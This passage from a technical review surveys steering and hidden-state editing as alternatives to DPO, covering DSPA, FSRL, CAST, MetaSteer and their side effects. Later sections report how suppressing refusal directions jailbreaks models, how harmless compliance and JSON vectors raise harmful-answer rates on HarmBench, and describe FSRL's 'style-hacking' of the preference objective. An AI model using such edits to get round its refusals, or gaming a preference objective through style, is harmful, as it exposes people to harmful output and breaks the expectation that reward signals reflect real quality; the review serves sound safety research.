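The figures also leave out training the SAEs and fine-tuning them, which took two further passes over the dialogues. All three models have public SAEs, but a developer whose model has none would have to train them from scratch. On Gemma-2-2B, skipping the fine-tuning made no difference to the average score across suppression, promotion and both together. On Gemma-2-9B, suppression scored 3.04 with the public SAEs and 3.48 with the fine-tuned ones, using the cheaper MT-Bench judge. DSPA also runs the output SAE at every token the model generates, which adds computation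 to each answer.

### What the suppressed features describe

To find out what DSPA learned, Wedgwood and colleagues summed each column of the Gemma-2-9B map and took the 50 output features with the lowest totals and the 50 with the highest. The lowest 50 include every feature that DSPA suppressed in the first turn of MT-Bench. GPT-5-mini described each feature based on passages that activated it, then sorted the descriptions into categories.

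| Category | 50 lowest (suppressed) | 50 highest | 50 random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversational manner | 34 | 28 | 15 |
| Grammatical words | 10 | 10 | 11 |
| Content | 5 | 7 | 18 |
| Position and formatting | 1 | 5 | 6 |

The feature with the lowest total stands for filler phrases that smooth a conversation. Others stand for polite openings, first-person views, and phrases that introduce an explanation. Features for topics such as food and cooking are rare.

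Changing the style of an answer can also change its content, as one MT-Bench example shows. Asked for a travel blog post about Hawaii, the unedited model began to describe how it would write one. When DSPA suppressed the feature for polite openings, the model introduced a draft and wrote it. A judge would reasonably prefer the second answer, even though the edit targeted only the opening. But Wedgwood and colleagues picked the example by hand, and they caution that an active feature does not fully explain the text.

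The descriptions are rough, and no human checked them systematically. Polite openings and introductory phrases appear among both the lowest and the highest 50, so the audit shows that manner matters but not clearly which manner is favored. Only one of the 50 suppressed features directly concerns safety. It has the second-lowest total, and GPT-5-mini described it as representing questions or statements about illegal or clearly harmful activities. In the public SAE, before fine-tuning, the same feature was described as hedging and expressions of confusion. Suppressing it might make the model less likely to write harmful text, or less likely to notice that a request is harmful and refuse. Wedgwood and colleagues ran no safety benchmark that could distinguish between these effects.

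### FSRL and formatting

Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, examined the same preference data by training an adapter on SAE features. Their method, Feature Steering with Reinforcement Learning (FSRL), reads the hidden state $x$ at layer 12 and computes a change for each feature:

$$v=\mathrm{sign}(z)\,\mathrm{ReLU}(|z|-\tau),\qquad z=W_a x+b_a.$$

A positive entry of $v$ amplifies a feature and a negative one suppresses it. If $|z|$ is below the threshold $\tau$, the feature doesn't change. With $\tau=1$, a $z$ of 3 gives a change of 2, −3 gives −2, and 0.5 gives none. Although its name refers to reinforcement learning, FSRL trains $W_a$, $b_a$ and $\tau$ with SimPO, a relative of DPO, plus a penalty that keeps most entries of $v$ at zero.

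Ferrao and colleagues used a language model to pick out "alignment" features, such as those for honesty and safety, and "style" features, such as those for lists, punctuation and markup. The adapter raised the share of style features among the active ones by 155% on Gemma-2-2B and 256% on Gemma-2-9B, and lowered the share of alignment features by 44% and 54%. They also switched off the adapter's changes to one group at a time. On the 2B model, the SimPO loss rose from 2.58 to 5.12 without the style changes but only to 2.63 without the alignment changes. On the 9B model, it rose from 2.46 to 3.21 without the style changes and to 2.67 without the alignment changes. Per feature, style mattered about 37 times as much as alignment on the 2B model and almost 6 times as much on the 9B model. They call this "style-hacking".

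However, the adapter's answers were very poor. The next table compares it with ordinary SimPO training of all the weights and with a second adapter that could not change style features. The AlpacaEval win rates are length-controlled.

| Model | Version | SimPO loss | GSM8K (%) | AlpacaEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Original | 6.99 | 53.45 | 8.48 |
| | SimPO, all weights | 2.19 | 4.40 | not reported |
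| | FSRL | 2.58 | 7.05 | 0.98 |
| | FSRL without style features | 3.90 | 1.97 | 2.93 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Original | 6.09 | 75.73 | 34.71 |
| | SimPO, all weights | 2.74 | 77.78 | not reported |
| | FSRL | 2.46 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| | FSRL without style features | 2.62 | 18.57 | 5.57 |

On the 9B model, FSRL reached a lower loss than full SimPO training, but the model could no longer solve any school mathematics problems. Ferrao and colleagues think that, without a KL penalty, the adapter pushed style features to extremes that overwrote the content. They present FSRL as a diagnostic tool, not a rival to fine-tuning. Its diagnostic value is limited, though, because full SimPO training did not ruin the 9B model's mathematics and so must have lowered the loss in some other way. The experiment shows that style alone can satisfy much of the preference objective, but it is weaker evidence that successful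 preference training works mainly through style.

In both DSPA and FSRL, the manner of a response matters more than its content, but the kind of manner differs. Only one of DSPA's 50 suppressed features concerns position or formatting, whereas FSRL relies heavily on formatting. The two projects used different layers, SAEs and categories. FSRL also started from Google's instruction-tuned Gemma models, in which earlier training may already have settled the conversational habits that DSPA corrects.

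### Style in the preference data

If methods this different both pick up style, the preference pairs may be the source. A model can learn from a pair only about the ways the two answers differ. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) studied these differences in seven preference datasets, not including UltraFeedback. They trained an SAE on the differences between paired answers, then measured how each feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred when length was held constant. Pairs produced the usual way, by sampling answers with a lot of randomness, differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer. Pairs differed more in substance in a dataset whose makers had asked a model for answers with diverse values.

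People across the datasets consistently preferred direct answers and structured formatting. But Movva and colleagues left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, so their results don't show that style outweighs correctness on such questions. The DSPA and FSRL audits may also partly reflect the biases of the AI models that labelled UltraFeedback.

The datasets conflict on safety. In HH-RLHF, answering a violent or illegal request instead of refusing lowered an answer's win rate by 14 points. On LMArena, a public site where users vote on anonymous answers, refusing lowered the win rate by 31 points, and voters often chose toxic text instead. A reward model trained on the LMArena votes scored 8.9% on a safety test where guessing would score 25%. Reversing the labels of the 1,000 most affected pairs raised the model's score to 46.2% without lowering its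 other scores.

Wedgwood and colleagues built one DSPA map from 1,000 votes from the same site, then known as Chatbot Arena. With the cheaper judge, it scored 2.85 on Gemma-2-2B and 3.43 on Gemma-2-9B, close to the UltraFeedback map's 2.97 and 3.48. They take this as a sign that DSPA doesn't depend on one dataset. It may also mean that MT-Bench mostly measures the stylistic preferences the datasets share. If so, two maps could have similar scores but opposite effects on refusals. They did not test for that. They warn that DSPA is no substitute for safety training, refusal policies or content filters, and that someone could use the same mechanism to steer a model toward harmful behaviour.

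## Direct Hidden-State Alignment and what DPO changes inside a model

Methods such as BiPO, RAHF and DSPA assume that a small change to a model's hidden states can do much of what preference training does. One way to test this is to compare a model's internals before and after DPO. A direct edit might replace DPO if DPO mainly shifts hidden states, but an edit that leaves the computations behind unwanted answers in place would be a poorer substitute if DPO removes them.

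### How DPO made GPT-2 less toxic

An influential early study is by Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*. They used DPO to make GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019, write less toxic text. Each of its 24 layers contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of 4,096 units that adds an update to the hidden state $x$:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)=\sum_i \phi(x\cdot k_i)\,v_i.$$

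The key vector $k_i$ determines how strongly unit $i$ responds to the hidden state, and the value vector $v_i$ is what the unit adds when it responds. The function $\phi$ leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns most of the negative ones into negative values near zero.

Lee and colleagues trained a linear classifier to recognise toxicity from hidden states, using about 560,000 labelled online comments. They then looked for value vectors that pointed in nearly the same direction as the classifier's weight vector. Several of these value vectors made insults and swear words more likely. The table compares DPO with subtracting a single vector from the last layer's hidden state. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

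| Intervention | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.453 | 21.7 |
| Subtract one toxic value vector | 0.305 | 23.30 |
| Subtract the classifier's vector | 0.245 | 23.56 |
| DPO | 0.208 | 23.34 |

The classifier's vector achieved 85% of DPO's reduction in toxicity at a similar perplexity. However, the test favours a linear edit because of how Lee and colleagues produced the toxic answers in the preference pairs. They used the same classifier to push GPT-2's hidden states in the vector's direction, then used DPO to train the model to avoid the resulting text.

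DPO barely changed the model's weights and left the toxic value vectors in place. Small changes across many earlier units together moved the hidden state away from the toxic units' key vectors, so those units responded less. Most of the individual changes pointed the opposite way from the total shift. This is possible because inactive units have slightly negative activations. If a unit's activation is −0.1 and its value vector changes by −0.3 in some direction, the unit's contribution in that direction changes by +0.03.

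Lee and colleagues concluded that DPO bypasses the toxic units without removing them. As evidence, they showed that multiplying the key vectors of seven toxic units by ten raised the toxicity score from 0.208 to 0.458, slightly above its level before DPO. The model evidently still had the capacity to produce toxic text. But the same change might also make the original GPT-2 more toxic, so the result doesn't prove that multiplying the vectors reversed what DPO had done.

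Later work disputes how much of DPO's effect this mechanism explains. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) tested this on several models by setting the activations of 256 toxic units to their values after DPO and leaving the rest of each model alone. This produced only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity, depending on the model, so most of the reduction must involve other units. The result is compatible with the finding that toxic units survive DPO, but bypassing them explains only a small part of the reduction.

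Lee and colleagues also asked whether changing only a model's bias terms, the fixed vectors that some layers add, could reproduce the shift. They left the question for future work.

### Residual Competition Maps

In *Direct Hidden-State Alignment*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) study other preferences and larger models. They observe that a model can often produce the preferred answer before any preference training, but not reliably. Their explanation is that some of its components support the preferred answer while others oppose it.

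A Residual Competition Map measures each component's effect by switching it off. The components are attention layers, which bring in information from earlier tokens, or the individual attention heads that work in parallel inside them. For component $i$ and input $x$, the effect is

$$\Delta_i(x)=C(M;x)-C(M_{i\to 0};x).$$

$M$ is the normal model, $M_{i\to 0}$ is the same model with the component's output set to zero, and $C$ scores how strongly the model favours the preferred answer over the alternative. If zeroing a component's output lowers $C$, the component's effect is positive, meaning it supports the preference. A second version of the map replaces the output with an average taken from preferred answers instead of with zero.

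ConFiQA, one of the tasks, gives the model a passage that contradicts what it learned in pretraining, and the preferred answer is the one in the passage. In one example, the passage falsely named Kering as the owner of Arsenal Football Club, and Llama-3-8B answered "Kering" when asked who owns the club. Attention layer 30 had an effect of +1.758 on the raw scores that the model converts into token probabilities. The model gave the preferred answer even though layer 1 had a larger, negative effect of −6.805.

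On ConFiQA, such conflicts appeared in 283 of 300 questions, with at least one layer supporting the preferred answer by more than 0.5 and another opposing it by more than 0.5. Conflicts appeared in 289 of 300 cases on TL;DR, where the model summarises Reddit posts, but in only 28 on IMDb, where it continues film reviews and positive ones are preferred. These counts are only roughly comparable because each task has its own scoring units and threshold.

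Zhang and colleagues then mapped a version of Llama-3-8B that another team had trained with DPO to follow the passage. DPO had changed the layers' effects by 1.00 on average, and eight of the 32 layers had switched between supporting and opposing the preference. Eleven layers still opposed it on average. For eight of them, the 95% confidence interval lay below zero, compared with only four layers before DPO. Like Lee and colleagues' results, this suggests that DPO can make a model favor preferred answers without eliminating the components that work against them.

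Removing every component that opposes a preference could remove useful knowledge. When a passage falsely stated that Tim Story directed the 2001 film *Planet of the Apes*, the model correctly named Tim Burton. With a single opposing attention head switched off, it repeated the false claim. This is one of ten examples that Zhang and colleagues picked by hand, so it doesn't show how often such reversals occur.

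The effects also come from switching off one component at a time, and the effect of changing several together is not the sum of their separate effects. A large effect in an early layer may partly reflect general disruption, because every later layer depends on that layer's output.

### The CAST controller

Zhang and colleagues use the map to decide where to intervene. Their controller, Causal Activation State Transition (CAST), is unrelated to conditional activation steering, which has the same abbreviation. They select the layers with the strongest effects in each direction, measure every attention head in those layers, and usually keep eight heads.

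CAST changes each selected head's output $h_i$ before the model writes it into the residual stream:

$$\tilde h_i=h_i+\alpha\,m\,g_i(h_i).$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength, and $m$ is 1 at tokens where the controller acts and 0 elsewhere. The learned change $g_i$ has two forms:

$$g_i(h)=v_i\quad\text{(constant vector)},\qquad g_i(h)=\frac{B_iA_ih}{\sqrt{k}}\quad\text{(low-rank)}.$$

The constant form adds the same vector $v_i$ every time. In the low-rank form, the matrix $A_i$ reduces the head's output to $k$ numbers and $B_i$ maps them back to the original dimension, so the change depends on that output. For example, with $k=1$, $A=(1,-1)$ and $B=(0.2,0.4)^\top$, a head output of $(2,1)$ changes by $(0.2,0.4)$, and an output of $(1,3)$ changes by $(-0.4,-0.8)$.

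The parameter counts follow from the sizes of the heads. On GPT-2-large, the main IMDb controller adds a vector of 64 numbers at each of four heads, for a total of 256 parameters. On ConFiQA, eight heads with 128 numbers each give 1,024. The largest controller, for GPT-J-6B on TL;DR, has eight heads with 256 numbers each and $k=4$, which gives $8\times2\times256\times4=16{,}384$.

Zhang and colleagues kept the original weights fixed and trained on 240 preference pairs for ConFiQA, 1,024 for IMDb and 8,192 for TL;DR. The loss has the same form as DPO's, with the uncontrolled model as the reference. For all three datasets, the scores in the loss are averages per token, whereas DPO uses the probability of the whole answer. All selected heads learn to promote the preferred answer, including those that originally opposed it.

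Editing hidden states differs less from editing weights here than the name suggests. As with the interventions that Xu and colleagues compared, a constant-vector controller that acts at every token is equivalent to a change in a bias, and a low-rank controller that does so is equivalent to a low-rank change in the weights that write the head's output into the residual stream. CAST's results are therefore relevant to Lee and colleagues' question about bias terms. A controller that acts only on the prompt has no equivalent weight change, because ordinary weights apply to every token. An operator can switch off either kind of controller, which matters for safety as well as convenience.

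### Results on three tasks

The next table compares CAST with DPO, BiPO (which trains one steering vector on preference pairs) and LoReFT (which trains low-rank edits to hidden states). For ConFiQA, "mention" is the share of outputs that contain the answer from the passage, and "exact" is the share that consist only of that answer. For TL;DR, a DeepSeek model compared each summary with one written by a person. LION is a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B.

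| Model and measure (%) | Starting model | DPO | BiPO | LoReFT | CAST, all tokens | CAST, prompt only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, mention | 59.42 | 88.92 | 81.98 | 82.96 | 81.93 | 82.52 |
| Llama-3-8B, exact | 3.71 | 43.99 | 70.80 | 52.05 | 0.00 | 64.65 |
| Qwen2-7B, mention | 39.26 | 79.30 | 84.91 | 89.94 | 82.96 | 66.75 |
| Qwen2-7B, exact | 0.15 | 3.86 | 75.15 | 77.25 | 16.31 | 24.95 |
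| GPT-J, TL;DR wins | 44.43 | 62.11 | 51.86 | 47.07 | 61.72 | 52.83 |
| LION, TL;DR wins | 71.39 | 84.67 | 78.03 | 67.48 | 79.10 | 82.81 |

Zhang and colleagues describe CAST as competitive with DPO. On most measures, the better of its two versions comes close to DPO or exceeds it, but neither version does so consistently. The version that acts on all tokens is 0.4 points behind DPO on GPT-J, with a 95% interval from 3.9 points behind to 3.1 ahead, and 5.6 points behind on LION. A developer would have to choose the version for each model and task.

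The ConFiQA measures also have weaknesses. "Michael Chaves, not David Leitch" counts as a mention of David Leitch, even though the model is rejecting that answer. The exact measure mostly rewards short answers, so the CAST output "Jane Conrad, a social worker and activist" scores zero even though it contains the right name. Zhang and colleagues also chose CAST's strength partly by how often it gave short, exact answers on separate questions, while the DPO models had no such tuning.

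On IMDb, the score is a classifier's probability that the text is positive minus its probability that the text is negative. DPO scored 0.860 with a KL divergence of 0.0183 per token from the starting model. The 256-parameter controller reached the same score at a divergence of about 0.0166, so it changed the model's token probabilities slightly less. BiPO and LoReFT did not reach that score at any strength tested.

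The map helped find good places to intervene, but a simpler method sometimes did better. On ConFiQA with Llama-3-8B, 62% to 66% of outputs included the right answer when controllers were placed at randomly chosen heads, compared with 79% for heads chosen with the map. The figure was 86% for heads chosen by how well a linear classifier could tell preferred from rejected answers. The map did better than the classifier on Qwen2.5-14B and on both TL;DR models. The choice of heads may not fully explain the ConFiQA differences, because the map's supporting and opposing heads were trained as separate groups, while the other heads were trained together.

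The comparison with DPO is even less controlled, because Zhang and colleagues used DPO models released by others and did not match the training data or computation. The number of parameters also understates the work involved. For TL;DR, they trained controllers at 16 heads, reviewed sample summaries from each and kept eight. A fairer test would train DPO and CAST on the same pairs with the same tuning budget.

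### DPO as a push in one direction

Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026), in *MetaSteer*, explain why a steering vector might imitate DPO at all. The argument concerns a single choice between two next tokens. Let $h$ be the final hidden state for a prompt $x$, and let $e_y$ be the output vector for token $y$. The model's probability for $y$ is $\exp(h\cdot e_y)/Z(x)$, where $Z(x)$ is the sum of the same exponential over all tokens. Then

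$$\log\pi(y^+\mid x)-\log\pi(y^-\mid x)=h\cdot e_{y^+}-h\cdot e_{y^-}=h\cdot(e_{y^+}-e_{y^-}),$$

because $\log Z(x)$ is the same for both tokens and cancels. Call the last bracket $v$. The quickest way to raise the preferred token's probability relative to the other's is to move $h$ along $v$. For a given pair of tokens, $v$ is the same for every prompt.

The two-token example used for RE-Control illustrates this. The hidden state $(2,1)$ gave "ethical" a probability of 27% against "it". If the output vector for "it" is $(1,0)$ and that for "ethical" is $(0,1)$, then $v=(-1,1)$ and the gap $h\cdot v$ is $-1$. Adding $v$ once moves the state to $(1,2)$, which changes the gap to $+1$ and raises the probability of "ethical" to 73%.

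The derivation does not extend exactly to whole answers. Suppose the preferred answer is "I cannot help with that" and the rejected one is "I can help with that". Both begin with "I" after the same prompt, so this token contributes nothing to the difference between the answers. At "cannot" and "can", the formula holds exactly. The word "help" comes next in both answers but follows different text, so the hidden states and the values of $Z$ differ. The $Z$ terms therefore no longer cancel, and the difference is no longer the product of one hidden state and one fixed vector.

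The second limit is that $v$ can differ between examples. Another preference pair may first differ at a choice between "The" and "Well", which gives a different $v$. Jafari and colleagues acknowledge both limits. They trace the idea of a common direction to *D-STEER* (Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025), whose title states the stronger claim that preference training teaches models to behave and not to believe. The derivation can't establish that claim, because it holds for any model with this kind of output layer, with or without preference training, and it leaves out how DPO's weight changes alter the hidden states for other prompts.

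Jafari and colleagues consider one fixed direction too restrictive. Their method, MetaSteer, uses the ordinary DPO loss to train low-rank adapters on the attention weights, so the resulting shift in the hidden states depends on the context. They trained one adapter per model on preference pairs covering many concepts, then compared its average shift for each of 150 concepts with the corresponding CAA vector, the simple difference of averages. The two agreed best for broad changes, such as switching language or output format, and less well for changes in how an answer develops or frames an argument. Another fixed vector might fit the argument-related concepts better, but the pattern suggests that whether a single direction is enough depends on the preference.

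### Replacing DPO or adding to it

Zhang and colleagues also added CAST to the DPO models. In one version they transferred the controller they had trained on the starting model and adjusted only its strength. In the other they trained a new controller on the DPO model.

| Model and measure (%) | DPO alone | Transferred CAST, all tokens | Transferred CAST, prompt only | New CAST, all tokens | New CAST, prompt only |
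|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, mention | 88.92 | 88.92 | 90.38 | 88.33 | 90.53 |
| Llama-3-8B, exact | 43.99 | 47.95 | 39.31 | 57.23 | 55.52 |
| Qwen2-7B, mention | 79.30 | 89.31 | 83.50 | 83.89 | 82.28 |
| Qwen2-7B, exact | 3.86 | 39.84 | 39.50 | 8.59 | 27.49 |
| GPT-J, TL;DR wins | 62.11 | 68.55 | 65.04 | 63.96 | 61.82 |
| LION, TL;DR wins | 84.67 | 85.55 | 87.01 | 82.62 | 84.67 |

The gain on GPT-J is 6.4 points (95% interval 3.5 to 9.5), and Qwen2-7B improves by 10 points on mentions. On LION the largest gain is 2.3 points, and its interval just includes zero. On IMDb, a transferred controller raised the sentiment score from 0.860 to 0.941, but the divergence from the starting model grew by about half. These results show that the two methods can work together, but not that the second method has to be a hidden-state edit. CAST also brought extra preference pairs and tuning, and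 further DPO training on the same pairs might have produced similar gains.

Combining DPO with a hidden-state method isn't always best. On Qwen2-7B, LoReFT without DPO scored higher on both ConFiQA measures than any combination of DPO and CAST, which is good evidence that a hidden-state method can replace DPO for this task.

The case for replacing DPO more generally is much weaker. ConFiQA, IMDb and TL;DR each test one narrow preference, and the starting models could often satisfy it already. Llama-3-8B mentioned the passage's answer 59% of the time before any intervention, and GPT-J's summaries beat the human ones 44% of the time. The ConFiQA models were also instruction-tuned chat models, so CAST did not have to produce general assistant behaviour. Ordinary preference training has to balance many preferences at once, including when to help and when to refuse. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026),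 in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, write that the practical generality of steering vectors "remains poorly understood", and the CAST experiments do not settle that question. The experiments support replacing DPO with hidden-state edits when a developer wants one specific behaviour that the model can already produce, and adding the edits to DPO when a test on the finished model shows a gain.

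## What steering does to usefulness and to refusals

A hidden-state edit also changes answers it was not designed to change, whether developers use it instead of DPO or in addition to it. It may make the model worse at mathematics or general knowledge. It may also change how often the model refuses harmful requests, an effect that few of the papers proposing these methods measure.

### A linear gain and a quadratic loss

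Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, derive how alignment and helpfulness change with the strength of steering, $r$, which is the length of the vector added at each steered layer. They define alignment for a single behaviour as the probability of an aligned answer minus the probability of a misaligned one, so it ranges from −1 to 1. Helpfulness is the probability of a correct answer to a question unrelated to that behaviour. For small $r$, they find that the gain in alignment grows in proportion to $r$ and the loss of helpfulness in proportion to $r^2$.

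The alignment result assumes that a flat boundary separates aligned from misaligned answers in the space of final hidden states. It also assumes that steering moves the final state toward the aligned side, with a margin $\Delta$. If $B_0$ is the alignment of the unsteered model, then

$$B(r)\ \ge\ \tanh\big(\Delta\lambda r+\operatorname{artanh}B_0\big),$$

where $\lambda$ converts the strength into the size of the shift in the final hidden state. The gain is linear because token scores are dot products with the final state, so a shift twice as long changes the gap between two scores by twice as much. For example, let $B_0=-0.5$ and $\Delta\lambda=0.5$. The guaranteed alignment is then −0.05 at $r=1$, 0.42 at $r=2$ and 0.90 at $r=4$. It levels off near 1, where almost every answer is already aligned.

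The helpfulness result assumes that steering changes the scores of answers to an unrelated question at random. Suppose that two wrong answers are equally likely, and that steering raises the score of one by $r$, lowers the other by $r$ and leaves the correct answer alone. The combined weight of the wrong answers is then multiplied by

$$\frac{e^{r}+e^{-r}}{2}\approx 1+\frac{r^2}{2}.$$

The parts proportional to $r$ cancel, and only the part proportional to $r^2$ remains. Doubling $r$ from 0.1 to 0.2 raises the extra weight from 0.5% to 2%. The full bound has the same form. If $P_0$ is the probability of a correct answer without steering,

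$$P(r)\ \le\ \frac{P_0}{P_0+(1-P_0)\,\alpha(1-\varepsilon)\left(1+\tfrac{1}{2}c^2r^2\right)}.$$

The constant $c$ combines $\lambda$ with the size of the random changes and a factor that depends on the question. The randomness assumption covers only the $T$ likeliest answers, which have a total probability of $1-\varepsilon$. The parameter $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1, and smaller values make the bound looser. The bound holds with probability $1-2/T$, which is 80% for ten answers.

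A toy case shows what the two rates mean for a developer. Let the gain be worth $2r$ and the loss cost $r^2$.

| Strength $r$ | Gain $2r$ | Loss $r^2$ | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 2.25 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 9 | −3 |

The best steering strength is $r=1$, and at $r=2$ the loss cancels the gain. These values depend on how much helpfulness the developer would give up for alignment, which the theorems can't determine. If lost helpfulness counts double, the loss becomes $2r^2$, the best strength falls to 0.5, and the loss cancels the gain at $r=1$.

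The helpfulness theorem is also weaker than the toy case suggests, because its upper limit starts above the true value. With $P_0=0.5$, $\alpha=0.25$ and $\varepsilon=0$, the limit at $r=0$ is 0.8, while the true value is 0.5. With $c=0.5$, the limit drops below 0.5 only once $r$ exceeds 4.9. The theorem therefore guarantees that strong steering reduces helpfulness, but the claim that weak steering reduces it slightly rests mainly on experiments.

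Wolf and colleagues also conclude that a long enough steering vector can guarantee an aligned answer to any prompt, including a jailbreak, and that no prompt-based method can do this. The guarantee holds only if the steering shift separates good answers from bad ones even on hostile prompts. It doesn't ensure that the model is still useful at that strength, since a model that refuses every request would satisfy it.

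### Experiments on Llama 2

Wolf and colleagues tested the theory on two versions of Llama 2 13B. They steered the pretrained version toward refusing harmful requests and rejecting racist statements, and the chat version away from both. They used Zou and colleagues' method to extract the steering vectors from contrasting inputs. Contrasting harmful with harmless requests did not work for the pretrained model because it answered both, so they contrasted good and bad responses to harmful requests instead, which resembles learning from preference pairs.

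In all four cases alignment followed the predicted S-shaped curve, and a steering strength of 2.5 was enough to change the sign of the alignment score. Helpfulness, measured on MMLU questions about international law, medical genetics and high school computer science and on HumanEval's programming problems, peaked close to $r=0$ and fell along a roughly parabolic curve on both sides.

They describe the loss at a strength of $r=2.5$ as "not too great", but their fitted curves are consistent with a large one. The fitted values of $c$ range from 0.33 to 0.66, which multiplies the odds of a wrong answer at that strength by about 1.3 to 2.4. A model that began with a 50% chance of being right would fall to 43% with the smallest $c$ and 30% with the largest. Direct estimates of $c$ from the noise in the model's scores were lower, at 0.1 to 0.4, so the theory predicts the shape of the decline better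 than its size.

### Prompt-dependent and trained edits

The quadratic loss depends on the assumption that steering affects unrelated questions randomly, and several methods covered earlier could break that assumption. Conditional steering edits only prompts that meet a condition, so ideally it leaves unrelated questions unedited. RE-Control and DSPA choose a new edit for each context, so there is no single vector whose length could be compared with $r$. The mathematics vector from PaLRS raised scores on school mathematics, but that was the task it targeted, and the theorem covers only questions unrelated to the target.

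Training could also break the assumption that side effects are random. Wolf and colleagues note that each update in preference training acts like a small steering step. Ordinary fine-tuning adds up many such steps over several behaviours, so its side effects need not be random, and they think this gives it an advantage in preserving helpfulness. That counts against the hope that hidden-state methods reduce performance less than DPO does. A trained vector such as BiPO's gets only part of this advantage, because its loss uses only the preference pairs and has no term that protects other skills.

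The general pattern, in which usefulness falls when steering is too strong, may still hold more widely. Xu and colleagues found that their utility measure peaked near zero strength for vectors, adapters and weight updates. RAHF, which trains an adapter toward preferred hidden states, did best on AlpacaEval at the middle of three strengths. Neither result shows whether the loss is quadratic.

### Side effects on other safety-related behaviours

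Wolf and colleagues count only correct answers, while Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) measure a wider range of side effects in *SteeringSafety*. Their benchmark, first released in September 2025 as SteeringControl, covers 18 datasets in areas such as refusal, bias, hallucination, reasoning, moral judgment and social behaviour (for example, flattering users or prolonging a conversation unnecessarily).

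Siu and colleagues compared five methods on instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. DIM and ACE find a direction by subtracting averages and then remove it from the hidden states. CAA, PCA and LAT add a vector instead, which PCA and LAT take from the main axis along which hidden states vary. The researchers used each method to suppress refusals and to reduce two kinds of hallucination and two kinds of bias. They searched over layers and strengths, and in the standard setting they discarded any choice that noticeably changed the model's next-token probabilities on ordinary instructions.

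Effectiveness is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves. A rise in accuracy from 80% to 85% closes a quarter of the gap to a perfect score, so it counts as 25%. "Entanglement" measures the change on everything else:

$$\text{Entanglement}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{d=1}^{n}\big(y_d^{\text{steered}}-y_d\big)^2},$$

where $y_d$ is the score on dataset $d$ and $n$ is the number of datasets outside the target. Changes of +3, −4 and 0 points on three datasets give an entanglement of about 2.9 points. Because the formula squares each change, an unplanned improvement raises entanglement as much as a loss does.

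Suppressing refusals was the easiest task, and DIM and ACE exceeded 50% effectiveness at it on the Llama and Qwen models. Effectiveness at steering bias stayed below 20%, perhaps because the models already scored well. Results on hallucination varied widely. CAA and PCA improved Llama's accuracy on one kind of hallucination by about half, but no method improved Gemma or Qwen much on the same test.

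Steering hardly changed reasoning, with entanglement below 2% in every case. It changed social behaviour and moral and political judgment much more, by over 10% on Llama and about 5% on the other two models. The largest drop in a social behaviour score was 76%. Steering to reduce hallucinations also moved the models' political answers, by up to 25% to the right or 28% to the left depending on the model. On Llama, one type of hallucination steering also made the model more biased and more willing to answer harmful requests, even when Siu and colleagues applied it only to prompts that met a condition.

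Papers on hidden-state methods often report stable scores on MMLU or similar benchmarks as evidence that the methods do little harm to performance. Siu and colleagues' figures suggest that this evidence is limited, because such benchmarks cover the abilities that steering disturbs least. The side effects also look less evenly spread than the random noise that Wolf and colleagues assume in their theory, since some behaviours change several times as much as others.

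Conditional steering reduced the side effects of unfiltered steering and was similarly or more effective for refusals and hallucinations. It did worse on bias, because questions about bias resembled the ordinary prompts that Siu and colleagues used for calibration, and the condition triggered too often.

Some of the most dramatic figures come from models jailbroken by suppressing their refusals, which no developer would do to align a model. Siu and colleagues compare steering methods only with one another, not with DPO or RLHF, so their benchmark doesn't show whether steering has more side effects than those methods. They cite earlier work in which RLHF increased flattery and political bias, so side effects of this kind are not unique to steering.

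### Vectors for compliance and JSON

Developers may also weaken refusals by accident. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) built two vectors entirely from harmless data. The first makes a model more compliant. They took 100 ordinary instructions, paired each with the opening of a refusal and the opening of a helpful answer, and extracted the direction that separates the refusals from the helpful answers. The second makes a model answer in JSON, a structured data format. They computed it from the difference between hidden states with and without a request for JSON in the prompt.

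Both vectors did their intended jobs. The next table gives results on 100 test prompts for each task.

| Measure (%) | Gemma 7B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests refused, no steering | 18 | 9 | 2 |
| Harmless requests refused, compliance vector | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| Valid JSON, no steering | 69 | 61 | 63 |
| Valid JSON, JSON vector | 81 | 74 | 69 |

Xiong and colleagues then gave the models the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard safety test, and measured the attack success rate, the share that received a harmful answer. Without a jailbreak, the compliance vector raised this rate from 2% to 38.5% on Llama 3, and the JSON vector raised it from 0% to 11.5% on Llama 2. With an automated jailbreak method but no steering, the rate on Llama 2 was 77%. Adding the compliance vector raised it to 95%, and adding the JSON vector instead raised it to about 89%.

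Two other jailbreak methods gave smaller increases, of 4 to 14 percentage points, on only 50 requests. The smallest increase is two more harmful answers, which could be chance.

The compliance result is less surprising than the JSON result. The compliance vector came from the difference between refusing and helping, and nothing in its training data limited the effect to harmless requests. On Llama 3, the harm also far outweighed the benefit, since the vector eliminated a 2% rate of needless refusals but raised the rate of harmful answers by 36.5 percentage points. The JSON vector is better evidence of an accidental effect because JSON has no obvious connection with safety.

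Xiong and colleagues explain both effects by how models begin their answers. A refusal usually starts in the first few words, and later words tend to continue the same way. They found that steering changed token probabilities most at the beginning of an answer. A model pushed to open with a bracket or a friendly phrase is less likely to open with a refusal. They also report that about 60% of steered harmful requests landed on the harmless side of a boundary in a two-dimensional plot of the hidden states. This is weak evidence because the plotting technique distorts distances.

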